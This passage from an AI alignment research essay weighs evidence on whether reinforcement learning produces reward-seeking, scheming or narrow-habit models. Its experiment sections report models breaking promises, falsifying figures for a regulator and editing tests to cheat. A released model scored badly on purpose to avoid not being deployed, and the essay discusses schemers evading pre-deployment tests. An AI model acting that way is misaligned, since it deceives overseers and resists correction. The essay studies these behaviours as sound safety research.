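The same commenter noted that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. The author accepts that the equations could describe any way of thinking that helps in enough environments, including seeking power as a means to other goals. They could also describe an agent that asks what the user wants, since that question is relevant to every task. Variety would strengthen that thought as well as thoughts about the grader. Variety favours reward-seeking over a general wish to help only if the scoring is flawed often enough that thinking about the grader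 earns more reward.

Suppose the reward is flawed in 6 of 40 environments. In those 6, a reward-seeker earns 1 and a helpful agent earns 0.5, while in the rest they earn the same. The reward-seeker's average advantage is then 0.5 × 6 ÷ 40 = 0.075. Adding more environments with the same proportion of flaws wouldn't widen this gap. Training could act on the gap faster, but any lead that the wish to help had at the start would be unchanged.

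### Foresight and the grader as part of the world

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that the essay merges the question of whether the agent plans ahead with the question of whether it treats the grading process as a fixed standard or as something in the world that it can change. His example is an agent that somebody builds to improve their health, with a reward based on their heart rate, sleep and step count.

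| | Grading is part of the world | Grading is a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans ahead | It plots to take over its own reward signal | It plots to force the user to exercise for ever |
| The agent doesn't plan ahead | It tampers with the signal by chance, and training reinforces this | It threatens the user by chance, and training reinforces this |

The author had explained earlier in the discussion that the essay contrasts taking actions that lead to high reward with thinking about the grading process and optimising for it. Byrnes was objecting to this explanation. The essay doesn't specify whether the agent thinks of reward as a grader's wishes, as whatever will update its weights or as a number in memory. The author also doesn't assume that a reward-seeker would behave badly. Without a grader, it might consider what a good grader would reward.

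Byrnes's distinction matters for the prediction because the four kinds of agent should transfer differently. A habit of overwriting one log file is useful only where that file exists, so it transfers no more widely than any programming habit. Planning transfers widely, but an agent can plan how to make users exercise without thinking about the grader. More varied training might therefore produce better planners without making them reward-seekers.

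### How an early lead can last

The essay's model starts with two ways of working that earn different rewards. The research group Geodesic has studied what happens when several options earn the same reward, or nearly so. In its toy models, the agent chooses among three options, and training changes the score behind option i in proportion to

πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where πᵢ is the chance of choosing the option, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the agent's average reward. With only two options, this gives the same expression for the growth of p as above, apart from a constant.

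Suppose an agent fails 80% of the time, succeeds by one method 12% of the time and succeeds by another 8% of the time. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward, r̄, is 0.2. The more common method gains 0.12 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.096 and the other gains 0.08 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.064. The gap between the methods grows with each update while the agent still sometimes fails. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect, and proves that the ratio between two equally good options always moves in favour of the one that started ahead. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

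Real training estimates its updates from a limited number of attempts, so luck also affects the result. When Geodesic started simulated runs with two equally likely methods, different runs ended up favouring different methods. Small batches and a high learning rate made this more common.

The two methods could also be two motives. Geodesic simulated an agent with an aligned motive and a misaligned one that led to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Every run looked identical during training, but the agent's behaviour in new situations depended on which motive had been more common at the start.

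An early lead is less secure when the rewards differ. In another simulation, honest work succeeded on 80% of tasks and cheating succeeded on all of them. If the agent starts by working honestly 10% of the time, cheating 1% of the time and failing otherwise, honest work gets an update nearly eight times as large as cheating does. Honest work becomes dominant first, but cheating still earns 0.2 more than the new average, so with enough training it takes over.

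These models cover only one task, and Geodesic lists training on many tasks as a question for future work. Together, its results and those of *Physics of RL* suggest that the effect of variety depends on how accurate the scoring is. When scoring is accurate, helping the user and pleasing the grader earn the same reward, so varied training would tend to magnify whichever thought was more common at the start. When scoring is flawed, varied training would shorten the time that a helpful start protects the agent.

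This makes the model's state before reinforcement learning important, and Geodesic aims to find starting points from which good motives survive the rest of training. Some evidence suggests that bad starting points matter too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on data that included examples of cheating, then trained them with reinforcement learning. Models that had at first resisted cheating increasingly exploited a loophole, and some gave up correct solutions to do so.

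### Evidence since March 2026

Nobody seems to have tested the diversity prediction directly, but newer work supports parts of the model behind it. The AI company Reflection used a similar equation while training Beam, a language model with about 500 billion parameters. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the log-odds of a behaviour change roughly in proportion to

g · π(1 − π)

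where π is how often the behaviour occurs and g is how much better than the alternatives it scores. Reflection fitted one constant on a single training run and then predicted gains in reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best the model could already do in several attempts. Reflection also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

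This is good evidence for the p(1 − p) part of the model in realistic training. It is not evidence about whether thoughts about the grader transfer better than habits do, and the prediction about variety depends on that.

An experiment with much smaller models bears on transfer. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on millions of written-out puzzle games in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best choice is to switch to the hammer. The researchers made this switch rare in the original games, then trained the models by reinforcement learning on nine such pairs of obstacle and tool.

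Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch to the alternative tool for none of the nine pairings, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its tendency to switch there rose by 93 percentage points. A general skill can therefore spread to cases where training never rewarded it, as *Physics of RL* assumes for reward-seeking.

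The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the number of groups of attempts expected to contain at least one successful switch. A run expected to have about 35 such groups had an even chance of success. When the switch was too rare for any run to learn it with the usual amount of training, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times as much. As in the essay's model, more training made up for the behaviour being rarer at the start.

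But the extra training didn't have to be varied. With the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs succeeded when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 succeeded when it saw each problem 64 times. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that practising a problem makes the model more likely to succeed when it sees that problem again. This counts against the idea that training must be varied for a rare general skill to become common.

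It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking because the models' habit of using the key was already settled and, unlike the coding agent's habits, couldn't improve enough to make switching unnecessary. In *Physics of RL*, repeating the same tasks would also give the local habits more practice, and variety helps reward-seeking by preventing that.

Højmark and colleagues also expect continued reinforcement learning to favour attention to graders, because paying attention to them scores well in many environments. More varied training corrected the CoinRun agent, but they add that it may not correct a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly would do well in every new environment. They found that one OpenAI model became more sensitive to graders over a training run, but a single run can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training.

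*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment that could test whether more varied training favours reward-seeking. Researchers would choose environments in which thinking about the grader helps, and fine-tune a language model so that it begins with a known tendency to do so. They would first train copies on one environment at a time to measure how quickly each skill improves and how far it transfers. They would then train copies on larger and larger sets of environments. If variety favours reward-seeking, a weaker initial tendency should be enough for it to take over as the set grows. Keeping the total number of attempts the same would separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training. Repeating the experiment with a tendency to think about what the user wants would test whether variety favours reward-seeking in particular or any sufficiently general way of thinking.

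## What measurements of trained models show

In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but an attached note described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number, reasoning that this would satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, hand-picked this transcript as an illustration, but they doubt that such tests can measure how much a model cares about graders. A capable model may notice the conflict in its instructions and conclude that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 did this in another transcript and wrote code in the style that users preferred. One model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that, so a reward-seeker can look like a model that cares about users.

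### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs by training it further. They use a language model to write thousands of fictional memos, blog posts and academic papers about a world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders give higher scores to code with single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then do programming tasks that mention neither preference. If what the grader rewards affects how the model writes code, the copy trained to believe that graders reward single quotes should use them more often than the other copy.

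The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Here p is how often a style appears when the model believes the grader prefers it, and q is how often it appears when the model believes the grader prefers the opposite. A positive Δ means the model shifts toward the style it believes the grader prefers.

The documents always set two parties against each other because an earlier version with one party failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and adopted it because it decided the leadership would want to obey the law. Similarly, a model might write what the grader likes because it assumes users like it too.

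The researchers used three style choices: two ways of building lists, two kinds of quotation mark and two ways of handling errors. They compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law. None of the styles makes a program work better, so a model driven only to write working code should show no gap between the grader and the others. A model driven to please its users should favor them over the grader.

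### OpenAI's o3 during training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, which are versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The researchers' estimated probability of each increase rounded to 1.000.

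The pairs without a grader were controls. If the late checkpoint simply acted more on whatever it had read, its gaps among users, leadership and European law should have grown too. They changed much less, although the gap between users and European law probably grew slightly.

The increase also varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

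Højmark and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty. They used a task in which the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

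| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a report to a regulator.

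The 9% is more informative than the 87%, because the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left the task unfinished, although the same documents described leaders who wanted the task done. A drive to finish tasks doesn't explain this. Both versions of the documents also made honesty more prominent, and at the early checkpoint both lowered the rate of broken promises. But prominence alone can't explain the difference between the versions, because both discussed honesty.

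These results are evidence against the view that o3 had only drives about its tasks. They don't show that o3 was a reward optimiser by Alex Turner's standard, which requires a model to give up the task for reward and tamper with the reward signal to get it. Højmark and colleagues didn't test for tampering, and a model can follow a grader's preference about quotation marks without giving up the task.

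### Other explanations for the increase

The late checkpoint might act more on the documents because its reasoning mentions them more often. Among the fifth of attempts with the longest reasoning on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned the preferences in the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. The grader's advantage still grew when the researchers counted only attempts in which the model correctly recalled a preference, but on those ten sets at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts met that condition.

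It isn't clear whether this effect should be removed. *Physics of RL* predicts that training makes models reason about graders more often, and counts this habit as part of what makes a model a reward-seeker. When o3 recalled the documents on the four original task sets, it almost always recalled what the grader wanted and hardly ever what anyone else wanted.

A more troubling possibility is that questions of coding style remind a good programmer of tests and code review, which are closer to graders than to company leadership. Højmark and colleagues suggest checking this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but haven't done so.

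When the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt, the late checkpoint sided with the grader no more than the early one did, and often less. They concluded that prompts are a poor way to compare checkpoints, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase. That expectation may have helped to select the method that confirmed it. But they also had other reasons, including that the late checkpoint follows instructions in prompts less reliably in general. And a preference for the expected result wouldn't by itself explain why the increase was mostly confined to pairs with a grader.

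### What o3 wrote about graders

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the same training run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They measured how often o3's written reasoning discussed scoring or oversight that wasn't part of the scenario in the prompt, which they call metagaming. Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and difficult engineering. In the task about falsified figures, it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

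This fits the prediction of *Physics of RL*, but o3's behaviour didn't always change when it thought more about graders. In one test, o3 could give a safety board a false copy of its answers to a survey about seeking power. It reasoned about more kinds of hidden scoring as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

The run also raises a problem for the usual explanation of reward-seeking. Redwood Research's case depends on flawed scoring, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya report very little successful cheating during this part of the run. Small flaws that nobody counted as cheating could still have favoured attention to the grader. Training may also have strengthened whatever thoughts accompanied a success, as Turner describes. A model that often wondered what the hidden tests would check, and then wrote a good program, would learn to wonder about this more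 often. This process could therefore produce the kind of model that Redwood Research expects.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming at the late checkpoint | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying figures in a report | 54.9% | 2.7% |
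| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the test with the figures, misbehaviour fell along with metagaming, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are trying to develop ways to tell these two explanations apart.

In the last test, the model learns that a high score will stop its developers from deploying it. The released model scored badly on purpose in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7%, and its reasoning suggests it did so at least partly to avoid this outcome. Of these results, this one looks most like the behavior of a model with a goal of staying in use, or of a schemer protecting a longer-term goal. It is still weak evidence for either, because the threat came from the prompt and the model may have treated avoiding it as part of the exercise.

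### Models trained to cheat

A model that learns to cheat might acquire only a narrow habit, such as editing the tests, or it might come to care about whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing unit tests without checking how they passed. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The researchers then trained the models on the documents about coding style and measured how far each sided with the grader when building lists. The table gives the average difference between the two copies, in percentage points.

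| Model | Before it learned to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents contained nothing about test files, so a habit of editing test files would not lead a model to build lists the way the grader prefers. The large change in gpt-oss-120b therefore suggests that it learned something general about pleasing graders, as Redwood Research's argument predicts. A collection of narrow drives does not explain the change well.

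Kimi's change was much smaller. Redwood Research had the impression that Kimi learned to seek reward more slowly, and the result would fit Kimi having learned a mostly narrow habit. But the documents described OpenAI's grader, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi. A model that cared only about its own score would have no reason to please another company's grader, so Kimi may have changed more than the experiment showed.

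In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two base models on a diverse set of coding environments that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated in new environments with a different structure. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and both trained models sought reward more than the base models did. The two studies may have used some of the same trained models, so they may not be fully independent.

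A drive to cheat can be general without being about reward. "Let's cheat" could mean "find any way to make the tests pass", which is a goal about the task in Turner's sense. This drive would carry over to new coding environments, but it wouldn't explain why gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's preferences about lists.

Yudelson and Ivanov did not find egregious misalignment, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign that o3 had taken on a malicious persona. This is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning readily produces long-term goals that conflict with what developers want. It would be weak evidence about a capable schemer, which would try to appear harmless, but a model that writes "let's cheat" is making little effort to hide its intentions.

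### Awareness of a grader inside Claude

A model can also think about a grader without writing those thoughts down. Anthropic looked for such thoughts and reported the results in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It ran most of these analyses on another version of the model and warns that results for the final version could differ significantly.

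The main tool was a natural-language autoencoder, which turns a network's activations at one point in a text into a description in words. Anthropic applied it to 50 random points in each transcript from training on coding tasks, and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader that the text didn't mention. Such awareness was common in environments where another model scored the agent's conduct and the agent could exploit that model's judgement. It was usually a passive belief that a grader existed, but in some cases the descriptions suggested that the agent was choosing its actions to satisfy the grader.

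In one example from the final model, a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history and used it to guide its own code. In its text, the agent presented this as ordinary engineering. The autoencoder's description of the agent's activations mentioned reasoning that had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader.

These descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic checked them with probes, which measure how far a network's activations point in a chosen direction. It found directions related to grading by comparing the activations for "The Assistant is writing code:" with those for similar phrases about training and graders. The activations pointed further in these directions in the transcripts where the autoencoder had detected awareness. Awareness of graders also increased over training, mainly in its passive form.

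Anthropic then suppressed the awareness by steering the model's activations away from these directions while it worked. The model became less likely to label small decisions as judgement calls, to draw attention to its own good conduct and to announce that it had followed instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour. The programs themselves changed little, although Anthropic did not measure this precisely.

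The result fits more easily with a kludge, in which a few habits of presentation depend on awareness of a grader and most programming does not, than with a model whose main goal is reward. If reward had been the main goal, we might expect suppressing that awareness to disrupt more than presentation. But the steering was mild, and a reward-seeker that relied on stored habits might keep writing the same programs for a while without thinking about graders.

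Other findings also suggest a kludge. Awareness of graders was low in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the presentation habits became less common, but awareness of graders fell only modestly. The habits must therefore also respond to other features of the prompt.

### What this means for a cheap pointer to reward

Anthropic also searched for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features, but didn't find it. Anthropic suggests that the autoencoders lacked a suitable feature or that its method of interpreting features was inadequate. Either could have happened because grader awareness is a complex concept made up of simpler ones, such as training, scoring and the judge.

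If so, the invented example with 40 environments understates how many bits it takes to specify reward. It gave reward a single entry in a list of a million concepts, which takes about 20 bits to pick out. If a network had to combine three entries, the pointer to reward would take about 60 bits, still far less than the 1,600 bits for a kludge. But the goal "do what the developers intended", with an exception for one badly scored environment, would also take 60 bits, so reward would be the shorter goal only if at least two environments had flawed scoring.

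The extra 40 bits could matter more in a comparison with a schemer whose goal needs only one entry. If each bit halves a goal's probability, the extra bits make reward about a trillion times less likely as a goal, but only 1.3 times less likely if the bias towards short goals is a hundred times weaker.

However, a failed search is weak evidence that a concept is costly. Anthropic could change the model's behaviour by steering along one direction, so the network may combine several ideas into one quantity that it can use like any other. The intended goal and many long-term goals may also be made up of simpler concepts, and Anthropic's search for grader awareness did not compare it with these goals.

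Judging by the evidence from o3, a pointer might even take fewer bits to specify. In one test, o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. It also came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario. If training can target any of eight related concepts scattered at random through the list, it needs about 3 fewer bits than it would to target one particular concept.

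These results all concern how much training it takes for a model to represent a grader, which a capable model may do whatever its goal is. Most of the awareness that Anthropic found was passive. The experiments show that models have the concept of a grader and that it sometimes affects their behaviour, but they don't show how much training must add to make it a goal.

### Whether the grader is a means or an end

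Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include models that please the grader for some further purpose. An agent that wants approval and one that wants paperclips would both switch to single quotes if they believed that the grader preferred that style and that their prospects depended on pleasing it. The increase in o3 therefore fits Redwood Research's reward-seekers and Evan Hubinger's schemers equally well.

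Redwood Research's honest test, in which developers truthfully give an agent control of its own reward, should in theory separate them, but only if the agent believes the developers. By the end of this training run, Schoen and Nitishinskaya sometimes found it hard to tell whether o3 thought it was being evaluated, so an honest offer might only lead it to look for a hidden grader.

Changing a model's beliefs through documents could avoid some of this difficulty. Researchers could teach two copies of a model that the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double ones. One copy would also learn that scores determine which models stay in use and how training changes those models. The other would learn that scores are logged and have no further effect. A model that wants a high score for its own sake should use single quotes in both cases. A schemer or a model that wants to stay in use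 should have no reason to favor them if it believes scores have no consequences. But if single quotes had become a habit, the model might keep using them whatever it believed.

The existing results also don't show whether the goal is about the model itself. A model might want to write code that graders like without caring about its own reward. To test this, researchers could tell the model about two graders with opposite preferences, one that scores it and one that scores another company's model. A model with a goal about itself should follow its own grader, while one that only wants to write code graders like would have no reason to prefer either.

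The four o3 checkpoints are unusual because they had no safety training, and they all came from a single run. OpenAI's released model gpt-oss-120b also tended to favour the grader before Redwood Research trained it to cheat, so the tendency isn't limited to unfinished models. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, and Højmark and colleagues do not know how well their method would work on long projects.

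### An experiment to compare the costs

No study has directly compared how hard it is for a network to form a goal about itself and a goal about the world. The closest is a check that Højmark and colleagues ran on their own method. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, using almost exactly the same amount of text for each. Before any training on the fictional documents, they asked each version whom it optimised for and observed what it did when the parties disagreed.

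| Trained to please | Named this party when asked | Acted on this party's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

Users were the hardest party to train a model to please, judging by the models' answers. Their actions showed no clear difference between parties, since each figure comes from only 54 attempts and could easily be off by 12 points. When the researchers later tested coding style, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. But the original model already leaned that way, so this may reflect its earlier training more than the cost of the goal. The researchers also taught the goals through examples of the desired behaviour, whereas the three views are about which goals form under reinforcement learning.

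A direct test would start with a model that has had no reinforcement learning and knows the relevant concepts equally well. Researchers would give separate copies different goals, such as a high score for itself, a high score for another named model, and software that works. For each goal, they would look for the smallest change to the network that makes the model pursue it in, say, 90% of new situations where the goals conflict. They could begin with a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, which was enough to produce a new behaviour in the self-knowledge experiments, then try larger or more compressed adapters and count the bits in each. The difference in bits between the goal about the model's own score and the goal about another model's score would estimate how much extra information self-reference requires.

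A small adapter might hold a habit instead of a goal. The researchers could check this by using the fictional documents to change what each copy believes about how to reach its goal. A copy that really aims at a high score should change its behaviour when it learns that the grader's taste has changed. For a long-term goal, the count would also have to include whatever lets the model work out that good behaviour in training serves that goal.

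The next stage would measure how much these costs matter to training. The researchers would take fresh copies of the original model, make sure that thoughts about each goal were equally common at the start, and reward only behaviour that served both goals equally well. After many runs, they would place the models in situations where the goals conflict and count which goal each model had formed. Suppose one goal needs 40 fewer bits than the other and forms in 160 of 200 runs. The odds are then 4 to 1, and

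2^(40a) = 4, so a = 0.05

where a is the exchange rate between bits and probability. One pair of goals couldn't establish this value, because something other than cost might have favoured the winner. With many pairs, the odds should grow as the difference in bits grows. If they didn't, cost would have little to do with which goals form.

The researchers could then add flawed scoring to a small share of the tasks and see how quickly it outweighs the difference in cost. They could also introduce thoughts about the grader later in some runs, to test Turner's claim that an early drive tends to stay. The measured costs would be upper limits, since the search might have missed a smaller adapter. Giving a finished network a new goal also may not cost the same as forming one during training.

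## What mix of goals the arguments predict

Even an exact measurement of each goal's cost wouldn't be enough to predict what a model will pursue. Cost affects how likely a goal is when everything else is equal, but goals also differ in how much reward they earn. The rough comparison with Bayesian inference in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests multiplying these two influences:

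probability of a goal ∝ prior × selection factor

A goal's selection factor is how strongly training favours the behaviour it leads to. Mallen recommends thinking of a model's motives as a draw from the resulting distribution over goals, instead of assuming that the model will have the goal with the largest selection factor. If a goal starts with a probability of one in a thousand and training favours it tenfold, its probability is still only about 1%.

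### Why one goal is unlikely to take over completely

With enough training the prior would often hardly matter, but developers stop long before that point, and Mallen expects them to do so even with dangerously capable models. Some parts of the prior last longer than others. A habit of imitating human text fades as reward pushes behaviour away from it, but unused reasoning tends to atrophy for as long as training continues.

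A model can also have several goals. Training preserves a goal if it earns reward in the situations where it is active, whatever it would lead the model to do elsewhere. Anthropic studied a model that had a goal of cheating when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes two ways a model could combine goals. In a weighted compromise, the model trades them off everywhere, like somebody who gives 10% of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some situations and a different goal in the rest. Kokotajlo's example is a company that maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck around it. A company that weighed profit against relief would already be funding relief for disasters elsewhere.

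A coding agent with an if-else compromise might obey its written rules in the 5% of cases where they plainly forbid something, and seek reward in the other 95%. Developers who tested it only in those 5% of cases would conclude that it followed the rules.

The intended goals could also survive as part of a mix, guiding most of the model's behaviour while a few smaller drives earn the reward it would otherwise lose. In the invented example with 40 environments, the goal of doing what the developers intended, with six exceptions, was such a mix.

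### A worked example

Suppose flawed scoring causes a model with the intended goals to lose a lot of reward. Suppose also that a kludge loses less, and that a model with a long-term goal earns almost as much reward as a reward-seeker.

| Main goal | Prior | Selection factor | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intend | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 15% |
| A kludge of narrow drives | 35 | 0.6 | 21 | 40% |
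| Reward | 15 | 1 | 15 | 28% |
| A long-term goal about the world | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 17% |

The products add up to 53. Dividing each one by 53 gives its share, which is the chance that a training run produces a model whose behaviour comes mainly from that kind of goal. Reward has the highest selection factor, but a kludge is the most likely result because its prior is much higher.

The next table makes one change at a time to the original numbers.

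| Change | Intended | Kludge | Reward | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 40% | 28% | 17% |
| Better scoring raises the factor for intended goals to 0.8 | 42% | 27% | 19% | 12% |
| Longer training applies every factor twice | 4% | 34% | 40% | 22% |
| The prior for long-term goals is four times as high | 10% | 26% | 19% | 45% |

Better scoring makes the intended goals the most likely result, while longer training with the same flaws nearly eliminates those goals. Longer training has much less effect on the odds between reward and long-term goals. Applying the factors ten times would favour reward by less than 3 to 1, so those odds would still depend heavily on the prior.

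The last row shows how the number of bits needed to specify a goal could affect the mix. Suppose long-term goals take 20 fewer bits to specify than in the example. If *a*, the exchange rate between bits and probability, is 0.1, this multiplies their prior by 2² = 4 and raises their share from 17% to 45%. If *a* is 0.01, it multiplies their prior by only 1.15 and raises their share to 19%.

### What shifts the proportions

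Developers can raise the prior of the intended goals by making them prominent. They train the model on a written description of how it should behave, and the model has already learned from pretraining how helpful people act. But pretraining can also make other goals prominent. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment in which models trained on documents about reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score) became more likely to do it. A model might also pick up goals from science fiction about powerful AI. It isn't clear how much of this would survive a long period of reinforcement learning.

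Flawed scoring lowers the selection factor of the intended goals, but it doesn't always replace them with a goal about reward. Suppose the written rules require a model to be honest, but the graders can't detect statements that are true but misleading. The model might keep honesty as a goal but gradually adopt a looser idea of what honesty requires.

Training might also change what the model believes. If a model loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer a faulty test expects, it might come to believe that its developers want it to hard-code answers. Mallen points out that this model would behave differently from one that wants to cheat. It would stop if its developers convinced it that they didn't want hard-coded answers, whereas a reward-seeker would stop only if it expected stopping to earn more reward.

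The number of reward functions mainly affects kludges, which have a selection factor close to 1 when there are only a few reward functions. A greater variety of tasks may instead favor general ways of thinking, including reward-seeking.

Penalties for slow reasoning favour habits over goals that require planning. They could also turn means into ends. Kokotajlo imagines an agent that gathers resources and flatters people because this helps it be a good assistant. Working out that connection each time takes computation, so training gradually removes the step, and the agent ends up wanting resources for their own sake. The process resembles the one in Redwood Research's atrophy argument, where a schemer becomes a reward-seeker, except that here a helpful assistant becomes something closer to a kludge.

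### When developers test models and discard some

Developers also select models by testing them before deployment. They might read a model's reasoning, look for cheating with a better grader than the one used in training, or set traps. They then reject or retrain models that behave badly. This can counteract the effect of reward in training, because a cheat that scores well there may cause a model to fail these tests.

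The honest test should expose a reward-seeker, which would take control of its own reward, but not an agent that wants to stay in use or make paperclips. Redwood Research doesn't expect a small amount of long-term ambition to keep a reward-seeker from failing the test, since the immediate reward would outweigh that ambition.

Suppose the developers in the worked example run a set of tests and discard every model that fails.

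| Main goal | Share before testing | Chance of passing | Share after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intend | 15% | 100% | 25% |
| A kludge of narrow drives | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Reward | 28% | 20% | 9% |
| A long-term goal about the world | 17% | 90% | 26% |

The tests remove most of the reward-seekers, which raises the share of models with the intended goals. The share with long-term goals rises almost as much in proportion, because those models nearly always pass too. The odds of a long-term goal against the intended goals were 9 to 8 before testing and are 8.1 to 8 afterwards. Agents that wanted influence in deployment for its own sake would also make up a larger share after testing, for the same reason.

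The result depends on how well such models can hide. A schemer might misjudge which situations are tests, or developers might use tools that read its internal computations, which it can't easily control. If these problems cut its chance of passing to 30%, the share of long-term goals would fall from 26% to 10%.

Developers often retrain a model that fails instead of discarding it, which creates further problems. A reward-seeker punished for accepting an honest offer might learn to disbelieve such offers. It might also come to care about staying in use, since accepting the reward now threatens its survival. Mallen adds that training on something too similar to the tests can make a model better at recognising tests, and thinks this happened to some extent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

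If retraining keeps producing models that fail, developers have to deploy a model they know is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. Redwood Research thinks it wouldn't be especially hard to avoid training against the tests if developers weren't racing one another.

### Path dependence and reflection

Multiplying priors by selection factors works only if the factors stay roughly constant during training. Mallen gives an example where they don't. An agent tries a crude cheat early in training, and the developers catch and penalise it a few times. The agent then never tries a subtler cheat that would have earned more reward than honest work. Whether training favours cheating therefore depends on what the agent tried first. Mallen considers strong path dependence of this kind somewhat plausible, and accepts that the behavioral selection model wouldn't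 be very helpful if it occurred.

A model's goals could also change after training if it reflects on them or reads what other copies have written. Mallen has since suggested that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Redwood Research gives two reasons to think goals about reward would not last. First, a model with a long-term goal has a reason to shape what it will want later, while a model with a goal about present reward has hardly any reason to do so. Second, the idea of reward offers little guidance in situations very unlike training, such as having complete control over the reward process.

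A long-term goal might only need to appear in one copy of a model to reach many others. Redwood Research describes how one copy could form an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because of an unusually ambitious task, and pass it on through shared notes or memory. If each of 200,000 copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of forming such a goal, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how easily such a goal would spread. But because a rare goal could spread this way, the mix of goals at the end of training may be a poor guide to the mix after months of use.

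### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development until they are far more capable than people. Kokotajlo wrote the *AI Goals Forecast* to accompany it. The forecast lists six hypotheses about the goals of Agent-3, a fictional model that does the work of a human research engineer and knows a lot about its own situation. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland estimated how likely each hypothesis was to feature prominently in a true account of the model's behavior.

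| Agent-3's goals come from | Mostly about | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | The world | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | The world | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | The world | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | The model | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, or generally useful aims such as power | Either | 50% | 80% | 50% |
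| Something else | Either | 50% | 90% | 50% |

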